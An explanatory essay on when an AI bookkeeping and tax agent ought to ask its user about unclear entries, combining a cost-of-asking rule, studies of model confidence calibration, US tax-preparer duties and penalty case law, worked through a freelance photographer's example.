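# When an AI Agent Should Ask Its User About Unclear Tax and Bookkeeping Entries

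## How an agent can decide whether to ask

Bookkeeping is recording what a business earns, spends, owns and owes. A bookkeeper uses receipts, invoices and bank records to enter each transaction in a journal, then transfers the totals to a ledger, which sorts them into accounts such as travel, equipment or sales. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, describes journals and ledgers in *How should I record my business transactions?* and holds electronic books to the same requirements as paper ones. Once a year, the business uses the ledger to prepare its tax return, the form on which it reports its income, subtracts the costs the law lets it deduct, and calculates its tax. A mistake in the ledger therefore tends to make the tax calculation wrong.

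Software has sorted bank transactions into accounts for years. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes how one method in that accounting program looks up the same company's treatment of earlier payments and takes a weighted vote. The method works badly for a new customer with no history. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and carry a task through many steps. It can do much more of the job, including reading the receipt, searching the email, posting the entry and filling in the return. Some entries, though, have more than one plausible treatment on the evidence the agent has. For each of these unclear entries, the agent must either pick a treatment or escalate, which means putting the decision to its user or to an expert. A wrong guess can cost the user tax and penalties, but a needless question takes up time the agent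 was meant to save.

For example, a freelance photographer in the United States might have an agent that keeps the books and prepares the tax return. Four things in this year's records are unclear. A $38 café charge may have been for a client meeting or just lunch. The photographer uses a laptop for editing, and the family uses it for films. A $9,000 deposit may be a loan from a relative or payment for a job. An assistant whom the photographer pays most weeks may be an independent contractor or an employee.

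### Who could settle the doubt

The agent may be equally unsure about all four, but it shouldn't handle them all the same way, because different people have the answers.

The bank line for the café charge gives a place, a date and an amount, but only the photographer knows who was at the table. The records also don't show what share of the laptop's use is for work. A more capable model wouldn't help, because neither fact is in anything it can read.

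The deposit is a case of conflicting records. Suppose a text message from a cousin mentions "the loan", while an unpaid invoice to a client happens to be for exactly $9,000. The photographer can probably clear this up, but so can a document, such as a signed loan agreement, and the agent may be able to find one without bothering anybody. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search existing records before or while it asks. Put some invented numbers into their formula: a 60% chance that an agreement sits somewhere in the photographer's email, and a 50% chance that any one search finds it if it's there. The first search succeeds with probability 30%. After one failure the chance for the next search falls to 21%, and after two failures to 14%, because every failure makes it likelier that there is nothing to find. Eventually another search costs more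 than it can be expected to save, and the agent should ask. (A fruitless search is also weak evidence that the deposit was never a loan.)

Whether the photographer's assistant is an employee is a question of unclear law. The agent may well need to ask the photographer who sets the hours and who owns the cameras. But if it simply asks "Is your assistant an employee?", the answer will be of little use, because that is a legal judgement the agent should refer to an expert.

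The law also leaves some choices open. US tax law often lets a small business either deduct the cost of equipment at once or spread it over several years. The agent may still face this choice after it knows how much of the laptop's use is for work. Neither option is the correct one, so the choice should follow the photographer's preference, which might depend on whether next year looks busier than this one.

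An agent that reports its doubt as a single number loses these distinctions. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that low confidence may come from a difficult action, which calls for care, or from an incomplete request, which calls for a question. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete as two separate numbers, and tested them on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. Averaged over five models, the agents' score for asking when they should, and only then, was 36% and 73% higher than with two methods that used one number. Household tasks are very different from bookkeeping, so these gains may not carry over. A bookkeeping agent would also need to distinguish a gap that the user can fill from one that needs a tax lawyer, which the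 second number doesn't do.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

Suppose now that the agent has found the right person to ask. Is the question worth asking?

Let p be the agent's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer being right. Let L be the loss if the answer is wrong, and c the cost of asking: the user's time and lost attention, plus any delay. If the agent decides alone, then with probability p nothing goes wrong, and with probability 1 − p the user loses L. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If the agent asks, the user pays c for certain and, assuming that the user answers correctly, loses nothing more. So the agent should ask when

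(1 − p) × L > c.

Equivalently, the agent should ask when p is below the asking threshold, 1 − c/L. Below this threshold, deciding alone has a higher expected cost than asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided that p is accurate.

For the photographer, we assume a tax rate of 30% and that a question costs $5, or about five minutes at $60 an hour. We count the loss from a wrong entry as the tax on the amount, without penalties or interest. For simplicity, we also assume that the café charge is either fully deductible or not deductible at all.

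The agent is 80% sure that the café charge was a client meeting. If it's wrong, the tax error is $38 × 0.30 = $11.40, so the expected loss is 0.20 × $11.40 = $2.28. That is less than $5, so the agent should decide without asking.

The agent is 95% sure that the $9,000 deposit is income. A mistake would cost $9,000 × 0.30 = $2,700. The expected loss is therefore 0.05 × $2,700 = $135, so the agent should ask.

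The agent should therefore ask about the deposit, even though it is surer of that entry than of the café charge, because the asking threshold is 99.8% for the deposit and only 56% for the café charge. With these figures, an expense under about $17 is never worth a question, even if the agent is guessing at random, because the tax at stake is less than the $5 the question costs.

A fixed confidence threshold ("ask whenever you are less than 90% sure") gets both entries wrong, because the agent would ask about the café and stay silent about the deposit. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed thresholds with a method based on 1960s decision theory, which it traces to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard. Under this method, an agent asks if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the burden of asking. The rule above is the special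 case with two possible treatments and a user who is always right. In one experiment, a model played a guessing game in which naming an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10. When the burden of asking was set low, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, and the best fixed threshold found scored 11.49. Across all tasks and levels of burden, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, have long since been superseded, but the reason for the result is arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

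Even when nobody has told an agent how to weigh mistakes against interruptions, it still behaves as if it had a threshold for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick, and neither a model's family nor its size predicted the figure. A 53% threshold would suit the café charge quite well but would be far too low for the deposit.

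L can also depend on which mistake the agent makes. If it records a real loan as income, the photographer overpays $2,700 and may never notice. If it records real income as a loan, the photographer underpays by the same amount, and the IRS may add interest and penalties. The threshold should then be higher when the agent is about to write "loan" than when it is about to write "income". *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single threshold can't express this asymmetry. The paper also covers users who will tolerate only a limited number of questions. The agent should then rank its unclear entries by expected saving, (1 − p) × L − c, and ask from the top until it reaches the user's limit or the saving reaches zero. The deposit, with an expected saving of $130, goes near the top of the list, and the café charge is left off.

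None of this overrides the law: US rules oblige a tax preparer to ask in some situations whatever the arithmetic gives.

### Users who don't know, errors that can be undone, entries that come back

The weakest part of the rule is its assumption that the user can answer. A photographer may not remember a particular lunch. If d is the probability that the user can't answer, the question costs $5 either way but helps only with probability 1 − d, so the agent should ask when (1 − d) × (1 − p) × L > c. Even if d is 50%, asking about the deposit is still worth $67.50.

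A wrong answer from the user is worse than no answer. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds a term for errors that survive review. If an error remains with probability r after someone has reviewed the entry, asking costs c + r × L, and the threshold drops to 1 − r − c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives the same expression for a small model that can pass its finished work to a more reliable one. Suppose the photographer, who moved money often that spring, has a 10% chance of misremembering the deposit. Asking then has an expected cost of $5 + 0.10 × $2,700 = $275, about twice the $135 for deciding alone. Asking costs less only if the photographer's error rate is below about 4.8%.

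But that calculation assumes the agent ignores its own evidence and records whatever the photographer says. A sensible agent would weigh the answer against that evidence. If it starts out 95% sure of income and the photographer, who is wrong one time in ten, says "loan", the probability of a loan rises from 5% to about 32%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Income is still more likely. Neither answer would change the entry, so the question wastes $5 rather than doing $140 of damage. The agent would do better to ask for something more reliable than memory, so "Do you have a loan agreement for this?" is a better question than "Was this a loan?"

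Some errors are also easier to undo than others. Before the photographer files the return, changing a ledger entry takes a minute. But an agent that relies on a later check needs to know how often that check catches mistakes. Suppose an accountant will review every large deposit before filing, catch 99% of the agent's mistakes, and charge $10 to fix each one. The loss from a wrong entry is then 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $2,700 = $36.90. If the agent is 95% confident, its expected loss is $1.85, and it can decide without asking. If the accountant catches only 90% of mistakes, the expected loss rises to $13.95, and the agent should ask.

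Asking is more worthwhile when a charge recurs. If the photographer goes to that café every week and one answer ("I always meet clients there") settles all fifty charges, the agent should compare the $5 with 50 × $2.28 = $114. Even three charges a year are enough to justify the question. This works only if the agent keeps the answer and applies it to the right entries, and a wrong answer would make all fifty entries wrong. *Learning from Accountants* (Northeastern University, 2026), an essay on software that assigns invoices to accounts, describes two related risks. People have to keep correcting the same error if the software learns too slowly, but software that learns too fast can form a habit from a single mistaken correction.

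### What "90% sure" has to mean

All of these calculations rely on p, so they are correct only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the entries it says it is 90% sure about should be correct.

Three hypothetical agents have each labeled 100 expenses of $100 "90% sure." A mistake on any one expense costs $30 in tax. Each agent calculates an expected loss of 0.10 × $30 = $3 per expense, which is less than the $5 cost of a question, so it decides all 100 without asking.

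| Agent | Right | Wrong | Actual expected loss per entry | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90 | 10 | $3.00 | Decide |
| Overconfident | 75 | 25 | $7.50 | Ask |
| Underconfident | 98 | 2 | $0.60 | Decide |

The overconfident agent does its arithmetic correctly, but its p is too high, so it costs its user $750 in wrong entries when asking 100 questions would have cost $500. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. For a $100 expense, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 83%, but if it overstates its confidence by 15 points, it will ask only when that chance is below 68%. The underconfident agent's error does no harm with $100 expenses. With $200 expenses, it would expect to lose $6 on each, so it would ask 100 questions at a cost of $500 to prevent $120 of losses.

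The nearest evidence to bookkeeping on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy comes from Sánchez (2026). *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* asked agents 41 questions, three times each, about folders of invented financial documents. When the folders held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got only 82.9% right. Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence for 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and got 94.8% of them right. When the same evidence was buried among irrelevant files, Fable 5's accuracy in that confidence range fell to 88.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably smaller than measured, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong over the format of a date or an amount. Even half the gap would matter. On a $500 expense, an agent that is 98.5% sure expects to lose $2.25 and decides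 without asking, but if it is right only 90% of the time, its expected loss is $15.

Other studies have found larger gaps between predicted and actual success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished programming work by a copy of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average, but the true rate was 22%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself a 61.7% chance of resolving open conjectures in geometry, but it resolved 10.3% of them. The model had chosen conjectures it thought it could probably resolve, and choosing problems this way tends to select ones that are harder than they seem. Neither result transfers directly to bookkeeping entries such as a café receipt.

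Not every model is overconfident. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on four decades of satellite records. GPT-6 Astra was right in 98.9% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 gave less than 70% confidence to over a third of its answers and got 79% of those right, so if it did the same in bookkeeping, it would often ask its user about entries it already had right. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, giving at least 90% confidence to nearly nine answers in ten but getting only 84.9% of those right. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable its confidence is. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of four-choice questions, five of fifteen models had worse confidence scores than a system that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence each time, though several of the five answered reasonably well.

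One can correct a steady bias in an agent's confidence by comparing its past confidence with its past results and adjusting. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex and removed almost all of the average error. But the adjustment could not help the model tell its successes from its failures. Given one of each, it would have assigned the success higher confidence only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that gets nine entries in ten right and assigns 90% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which entries to ask about.

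The adjustment must also be based on past transactions that reflect the real mix of types. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a classifier whose developers added artificial examples of rare transaction types, then had to recalibrate it on real transactions from two companies to restore the true mix. The Northeastern essay raises a more basic problem. "90% sure" means right in nine out of ten comparable cases, but nobody has defined "comparable". An agent could be right about 99% of phone bills and only 60% of transfers from relatives, yet look well calibrated over the whole year.

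For large entries, the agent may have too few past cases to learn from. To decide alone about the $9,000 deposit, it would have to be wrong less than about once in 540 times. By the standard formula, which Lonkar gives, demonstrating an error rate that low with 95% statistical confidence takes roughly 1,600 comparable, independent deposits without a single mistake. The photographer gets perhaps three a year. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence about such a deposit may be right, but nobody could have checked that figure on the photographer's books, and asking costs $5.

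## When US rules require a tax preparer to ask, disclose or decline

US law partly determines how paid tax preparers handle unclear entries. Sometimes a preparer must ask the client about an entry. Sometimes the client can safely adopt a doubtful treatment only by disclosing it to the IRS. If a treatment has too little legal support, the preparer must refuse to put it on the return. An agent could use much of this as its policy for when to escalate.

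Different rules bind different tax preparers. Section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Understatement of taxpayer's liability by tax return preparer*, sets penalties for people who prepare returns for pay. Treasury Circular 230 governs lawyers, certified public accountants (CPAs) and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains, citing the 2014 appeals court decision *Loving v. IRS*, that preparing a return doesn't by itself count as representing someone. Someone who only fills in returns for pay can therefore work outside the circular but still faces the penalties in section 6694. The AICPA, the professional body for American CPAs, enforces its own Statements on Standards for Tax Services against its members. An AI agent is none of these people, so this section uses the rules only as a model of when to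 ask and leaves aside who is liable for the agent's mistakes.

### How much support a tax position needs

Suppose the photographer also paid $20,000 for a course in film-making. Under Treasury regulations, people can deduct a course that improves their skills in their present trade, but not one that qualifies them for a new trade. Two tax lawyers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether film-making is a new trade for a photographer. Deducting the course is a tax position, meaning a way of treating an item on a return. At the 30% tax rate we assumed earlier, the deduction saves $6,000.

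Nobody can be sure what a court would decide, so the rules grade tax positions by how well the law supports them. The lowest acceptable grade is a *reasonable basis*, which the regulations set well above "not frivolous". A position that is merely arguable doesn't meet it. *Substantial authority* is a higher standard. A position meets it if the statutes, regulations, court decisions and IRS rulings in its favour carry substantial weight compared with those against it. An accountant's opinion doesn't count as authority. A position is *more likely than not* correct if its chance of being upheld is greater than 50%.

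| Support for the position | Usual percentage | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a reasonable basis | Below about 20% (informal) | Preparer must decline | Preparer must decline |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% (informal) | Preparer and taxpayer both risk a penalty | Acceptable |
| Substantial authority | About 40% (informal) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| More likely than not | Above 50% (in the regulations) | Acceptable; tax shelters need this level | Acceptable |

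The 20% and 40% figures are practitioners' rules of thumb. They don't appear in any statute or current regulation, and some practitioners use different figures. An agent therefore shouldn't treat 40% as an exact cutoff between safe and unsafe.

The Tax Adviser's *Understanding the updated tax ethical standards* explains that under the AICPA's own standard, a member must believe in good faith that each position on a return they prepare or sign has a "realistic possibility" of surviving a challenge, unless the position has a reasonable basis and the taxpayer discloses it. Practitioners usually take a realistic possibility to mean about a one-in-three chance. Members must also meet any higher standard the tax authority sets, so substantial authority is normally the standard that matters on a federal return.

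A taxpayer usually discloses a position by attaching Form 8275, which identifies the item and describes the relevant facts. A position that contradicts a regulation needs Form 8275-R instead. Disclosure can remove the penalty for being wrong, but it doesn't make the position more likely to be correct.

### What the penalties do to the choice

Under section 6694, a preparer owes a penalty if a return understates the client's tax because of an unreasonable position that the preparer knew or should have known about. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's income from preparing that return, so a preparer who charged $600 would pay $1,000, and one who charged $4,000 would pay $2,000. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. A preparer who had reasonable cause for the understatement and acted in good faith doesn't pay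 the penalty for an unreasonable position.

Section 6662 sets the taxpayer's penalty at 20% of the underpaid tax if the taxpayer was negligent or the understatement of income tax was substantial. For an individual, "substantial" means more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. The 10% becomes 5% for anyone who claims the deduction for qualified business income, as many freelancers do. If the photographer wrongly records the $9,000 deposit as a loan, the $2,700 understatement is too small to be substantial by itself, so the IRS would have to show negligence. If the photographer deducts the film-making course and the deduction is disallowed, the $6,000 understatement is large enough to be substantial, and the penalty could be 20% of it, or $1,200.

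Suppose the course has 25% support, which is a reasonable basis but not substantial authority. Suppose too that the IRS is certain to challenge the deduction, and ignore interest and professional fees. The photographer has three options:

- Leave the deduction out and pay $6,000 for certain.
- Claim it without disclosure, at an expected cost of 0.75 × $7,200 = $5,400.
- Claim it with disclosure, at an expected cost of 0.75 × $6,000 = $4,500.

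Disclosure saves $900 on average. Leaving out the form makes sense only if the photographer hopes the IRS won't examine the return, and Circular 230 bars practitioners from relying on that possibility in written advice.

### When the preparer has to ask

Treasury Regulation 1.6694-1(e) covers how far a preparer must check the facts, separately from the rules on legal support. A preparer can rely in good faith on what the client provides and doesn't have to audit the client's books, but can't ignore the implications of that information or of anything else the preparer knows. If the information looks incorrect or incomplete, the preparer must make reasonable inquiries. Section 10.34 of Circular 230 sets nearly the same duty for practitioners and also requires inquiries when information is inconsistent with an important fact.

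The preparer's duty is to ask, and a preparer who has asked isn't responsible for what the client conceals. In one of the regulation's examples, a preparer notices that a client hasn't supplied this year's interest statement for a bank account that earned significant interest last year. The preparer asks whether there was any other income, and the client hands over the missing statement but doesn't mention a second account. The preparer owes no penalty, because they asked a sensible question and didn't know about the second account.

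The preparer must also ask about any fact the law makes a condition of a deduction. If the law requires a particular document, for instance, the preparer needs to find out whether the client has it and can't rely only on the client's statement that the expense was deductible.

A preparer who had seen both the cousin's text message and the unpaid invoice would have to ask about the photographer's $9,000 deposit, and so would an agent that followed the cost rule. To apply the cost rule, though, the agent needs an accurate confidence figure, which it may not have for large, rare deposits. The preparer's rule requires only a visible conflict in the records, so an agent could follow it even if its confidence were badly calibrated.

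Congress left less to the preparer's judgement for some tax benefits. Section 6695(g) covers the earned income tax credit, the child tax credit and related credits, the American opportunity credit for college costs, and head-of-household status, which gives lower tax rates to some unmarried people who support a household. For a return claiming any of these, a paid preparer must complete the Form 8867 checklist and work out the amount of any credit. The preparer must also ask about information that looks incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete, record the questions and answers at the time, and keep the records for three years.

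In one of the regulation's examples, a 22-year-old client who has never married reports two sons, aged 10 and 11. The preparer must ask how the boys are related to the client and record the answer, even though they could be adopted and the claim may be valid.

The base penalty is $500 for each failure, and inflation adjustments have raised it above $600. It applies even if the client turns out to qualify for the benefit, because the offence is the failure to check. If the photographer were a single parent, an agent that followed this rule would ask where the child had lived during the year, even if it was 99.9% sure of the answer. Filling in the checklist, Form 8867, isn't enough either, and an agent could easily do that perfectly without asking anyone anything. The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* warns that tax software needs very little input to complete the form, while the professional duty calls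 for more thorough questioning.

### Legal support is not confidence

The grades of legal support measure how well the law backs a position. They are easy to confuse with an agent's confidence that its own answer is right, because both can be expressed as percentages. Under the regulations, a taxpayer's belief that a position has substantial authority is irrelevant to whether it does, and an agent's confidence in a deduction likewise adds nothing to its legal support.

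Suppose the agent reads the case law on courses and concludes that the film-making deduction has 40% support. It is 99% sure that a careful tax lawyer would arrive at about the same figure. If the agent tells the photographer "I'm 99% sure about the course", the photographer will probably think the deduction is safe, even though a court would be more likely to reject it than accept it.

The opposite mistake is to put the 40% into the cost rule as if it were the agent's confidence. The expected loss from deciding alone then looks like 0.60 × $6,000 = $3,600, so the agent asks the photographer whether the course is deductible, but the photographer doesn't know. Searching for more cases won't help much either, because the agent has already found the relevant law and it is unsettled.

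What the agent should do is explain the position and let the photographer choose. It might write:

"A court would probably reject this deduction. I'd put the chance of it being upheld at about 40%. If you claim it and lose, you'll owe $6,000 plus interest. You could also owe a $1,200 penalty, but attaching a disclosure form should protect you from that. Do you want to claim the deduction and attach the form, or not claim it?"

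This message leaves out the agent's 99% confidence in its reading of the cases, which the agent uses to decide whether to send the message. If it were only 60% confident, it should first refer the cases to a tax lawyer. The message includes the penalty and the form because section 10.34 requires practitioners to tell clients about penalties they are reasonably likely to face and about any chance to avoid them through disclosure. It recommends the form because 40% is close to the informal threshold for substantial authority, and an IRS examiner might put the support lower. Some people would still rather pay $6,000 than argue with the IRS, and the agent can't look up whether this user is one of them.

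CPAs who use AI have to make the same distinction. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* describes a CPA who asks a chatbot a tax question, reviews the answer and concludes that it is correct. The CPA must still decide whether the position has enough legal support before using the answer on a return, because the correct answer could be that the position is weak.

### The laptop and the assistant

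The laptop raises mainly a question of fact, and the duty to inquire covers missing facts, so the agent has to ask how much of the laptop's use is for work. It can then accept a reasonable answer without demanding a log of every hour. The AICPA standards let a CPA use a client's estimates if the CPA exercises professional judgement, and The Tax Adviser's column on the updated standards applies this to a much messier case. Two brothers with a plumbing business have kept poor books and paid some expenses in cash that never appeared on a bank statement. Their CPAs can use the brothers' estimates of these costs but should make reasonable inquiries about them.

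The agent should also avoid making an estimate look more exact than it is. If the photographer says "about 70%", the agent should record 70%, not 71.4% calculated from five days in seven.

If the photographer says "about half", the agent should ask again. Section 179, which lets a business deduct equipment at once, applies only if business use is more than half, so 45% and 55% can lead to different treatments. If the photographer says "all of it" but the agent has seen that the family watches films on the laptop, the answer conflicts with what the agent knows. On a $2,000 laptop, the difference between 70% and 100% business use is only $180 in tax, but a preparer who knew about the films would still have to ask a further question before accepting the answer.

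Disclosing the laptop deduction on Form 8275 wouldn't help if the photographer had no basis for the figure. The form is meant for unsettled law and gives no protection for an item that the taxpayer can't substantiate.

Classifying the photographer's assistant involves questions of both fact and law. Besides asking about the hours and the cameras, the agent should ask whether the assistant works for anyone else and whether they get paid when a job falls through. An expert can then judge how well those facts support treating the assistant as an independent contractor.

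The photographer can generally deduct the assistant's pay whether the assistant is an employee or a contractor. The main difference is in payroll taxes, which an employer must withhold and partly pay. In 2007 Congress extended the preparer penalties in section 6694 from income tax to the code's other taxes, including payroll taxes. So if the photographer sets the hours, owns all the equipment and pays the assistant every week whether or not there is work, and the expert finds no reasonable basis for contractor status, a paid preparer would have to decline to prepare a return that treated the assistant as a contractor, even if the photographer insisted. An agent that normally follows its user's instructions would need an exception for such cases.

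The photographer can also file Form SS-8 to ask the IRS to decide, though an answer often takes six months or more. The IRS Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, discussed both this form and preparers' use of AI in its latest annual report, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Advisory Council Issues Annual Report With 33 Recommendations* (2026).

### How much of an AI's work a preparer must check

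Since January 2024, the AICPA standards have included a rule on tools, a term that expressly covers AI. A member may reasonably rely on a tool but must exercise professional judgement and care, and must still meet all other professional obligations. The amount of checking required depends on the tool. The Tax Adviser's article on technology and tax standards suggests that a spreadsheet's ordinary arithmetic needs little review, while a CPA should check a chatbot's sources, its logic and how it applied the law to the facts. The article, written by contributors from the accounting firm Crowe, is one of the few professional sources to consider the effort of checking. It adds that a CPA who had to verify every result might get no real benefit from the tool.

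On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility issued guidelines on how Circular 230 applies to AI. Practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and qualified professionals must make the final decisions, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. Practitioners also "must thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before these go to a client or the IRS, according to the guidelines as quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*. If a practitioner can't see how a system reached its result, relying on that result in written advice may be unreasonable. The IRS also says its own employees shouldn't use generative AI to make binding determinations, as TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*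 (2026) reports.

These guidelines explain how existing duties apply to AI software, and they may soon change. The edition of Circular 230 that the IRS listed as current in February 2026 dates from June 2014. According to The Tax Adviser, the IRS Advisory Council's November report said that the IRS should revisit its AI guidance because the existing standards predate the tools now common in tax practice. The AICPA has also asked for clarification, mainly about fees, because the guidelines suggest that practitioners should pass savings from AI on to their clients.

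If a professional must review everything, an agent's questions also help the reviewer see where to look. A return with four flagged entries is much easier to check than one in which every entry looks equally certain. The Tax Adviser's column on SSTS 1.4 similarly recommends tools that can answer "unknown" as generally more suitable than tools that may invent a result when they find nothing. By that standard, a bookkeeping agent that must always choose an account is unsuitable because it can't answer "unknown".

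### Where the rules suit an agent badly

The biggest gap is that the rules don't specify how much of a client's time a missing fact is worth, and an agent needs a figure for this. Suppose the photographer's records contain 200 charges of $30 with no stated purpose, and the agent classifies 90% of them correctly. If the agent decides alone, the expected amount of wrong tax is 200 × 0.10 × $9 = $180, while asking about every charge would take $1,000 worth of the photographer's time. A duty to ask whenever information looks incomplete makes no allowance for this difference. The word "reasonable" in "reasonable inquiries" leaves some room, and a sensible human preparer would ask one general question about all 200 charges.

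A preparer who charges $600 faces the same $1,000 penalty whether an unreasonable position understates the client's tax by $50 or by $50,000. The preparer therefore has a reason to be careful about small items, even when the client might not want to pay for that care. An agent that copied the preparer's incentives would ask too often about trivial deductions, so agents should weigh the client's possible loss when deciding whether to ask, and treat the legal duties as a minimum.

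The rule on good-faith reliance is also a poor fit, because it assumes that the client supplied the information. A human preparer typically receives a total for business meals from a client who knows which meals were for business. But if an agent that keeps the books guesses that the $38 café charge was a client meeting, it would be relying on its own guess when it later prepares the return. Such an agent should record which entries the photographer confirmed and which it inferred, and shouldn't treat its inferences as information from the client.

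An agent's access to records could increase the number of questions it has to ask. A preparer doesn't have to search a client's email for contradictions, but an agent may already have read all of it, including a message showing that the photographer was on a family holiday on the day of the café charge. A preparer can't ignore what they actually know. If the same principle applied to everything an agent had read, the agent would find far more inconsistencies than a human preparer would. It could settle many from other documents but would have to ask about the rest, and the rules give no guidance on which of those are too small to matter.

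The number of returns an agent handles is a further difficulty. *Avoiding Tax Return Preparer Penalties*, a legal outline, notes that the reasonable-cause exception doesn't cover repeating the same or similar errors on numerous returns. A human preparer who misunderstands the rule on courses might repeat the mistake for a few clients before somebody notices, while an agent could in a single filing season repeat it for every freelancer who uses the agent.

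## Who pays when tax software or an AI agent is wrong

In the United States, the taxpayer is responsible for the return, no matter who or what prepared it. Suppose the agent records the photographer's $9,000 deposit as a loan, and the IRS later establishes that it was payment for a job. The photographer owes the $2,700 in tax that was due all along, plus interest. If the IRS also shows negligence, the 20% penalty adds $540. The agent can't owe anything, and the company that made it may not either. In *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, warns people not to rely solely on AI for tax advice, because they remain responsible for what their returns report.

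### When a taxpayer can escape the penalty

Section 6664(c) of the tax code removes the penalty, but not the tax or the interest, if the taxpayer had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Under the 2014 text of the Internal Revenue Service's regulation on this defence, the most important factor is generally how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the right tax. An isolated slip in arithmetic or copying doesn't usually defeat the defence. In one of the regulation's examples, a man puts off his return until April 15, rushes through it and makes numerous errors, some of them to his own disadvantage. He has no defence, even though he plainly wasn't trying to cheat.

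Taxpayers can also defend themselves by showing that they relied on an adviser. The U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r* (2000) gives the usual test. The taxpayer must prove that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement. The case concerned doctors whose medical practices had deducted large payments into a life insurance scheme. They failed all three parts of the test. Their claimed adviser was the insurance agent, who wasn't a tax professional and stood to gain from the sale. In a 2026 case on research credits, however, the Tax Court accepted a couple's reliance on a large specialist advisory firm, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

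The doctors also argued that certified public accountants had prepared their returns and so must have agreed with the deductions. The court answered that preparing a return doesn't mean an accountant has given an opinion on every item in it. A preparer's oversight doesn't count as advice either. The Journal of Accountancy's *No Reasonable Cause Defense for Preparer's Omission* (2011) describes a couple who had to pay the penalty after their preparer left out a gain of nearly $3.4 million, apparently by accident.

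This is a problem for users whose agent settles unclear entries without telling them. If the agent records the deposit as a loan and never mentions it, the photographer has received no advice about the deposit to rely on.

### Blaming the software

Taxpayers have been blaming tax software for years, and they usually lose. *Lam v. Commissioner*, decided by Judge Wherry in 2010, is typical. Aileen Lam used TurboTax to prepare her own returns and, two years in a row, deducted rental and trading losses in ways the law didn't allow. The judge accepted that the mistakes were honest but upheld penalties of $1,013.80 and $867.80, because Lam hadn't consulted a professional or looked up the IRS's instructions. The second year's understatement was too small to count as substantial, so that penalty rested on negligence alone, as it would for the photographer's deposit. Dinesen Tax's *Turbo Tax Defense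 Shot Down Again* (2010) reports that the court also rejected the software defence that year from a couple who had deducted over $40,000 of gambling losses despite having no winnings.

In those cases the program did what its users told it to do, but the Busches said theirs hadn't. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, and Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* recounts their claim that the software wouldn't accept cents and turned the figure into $2,120,125. Anyone who read the finished return could have seen the error, and the title of Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* indicates that not reviewing it weakened their case.

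In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), Special Trial Judge Armen excused a similar mistake. Olsen's wife had received interest from a trust, reported on a form the couple had never seen. Olsen bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software to deal with it and entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but made an error that left the interest off the return. He reviewed the return and ran the program's checks before filing but didn't find the error. The tax shortfall was $9,297, far more than Lam's in either year, but Olsen didn't have to pay the $1,859 penalty. The decision came from a procedure for small cases and can't serve as precedent.

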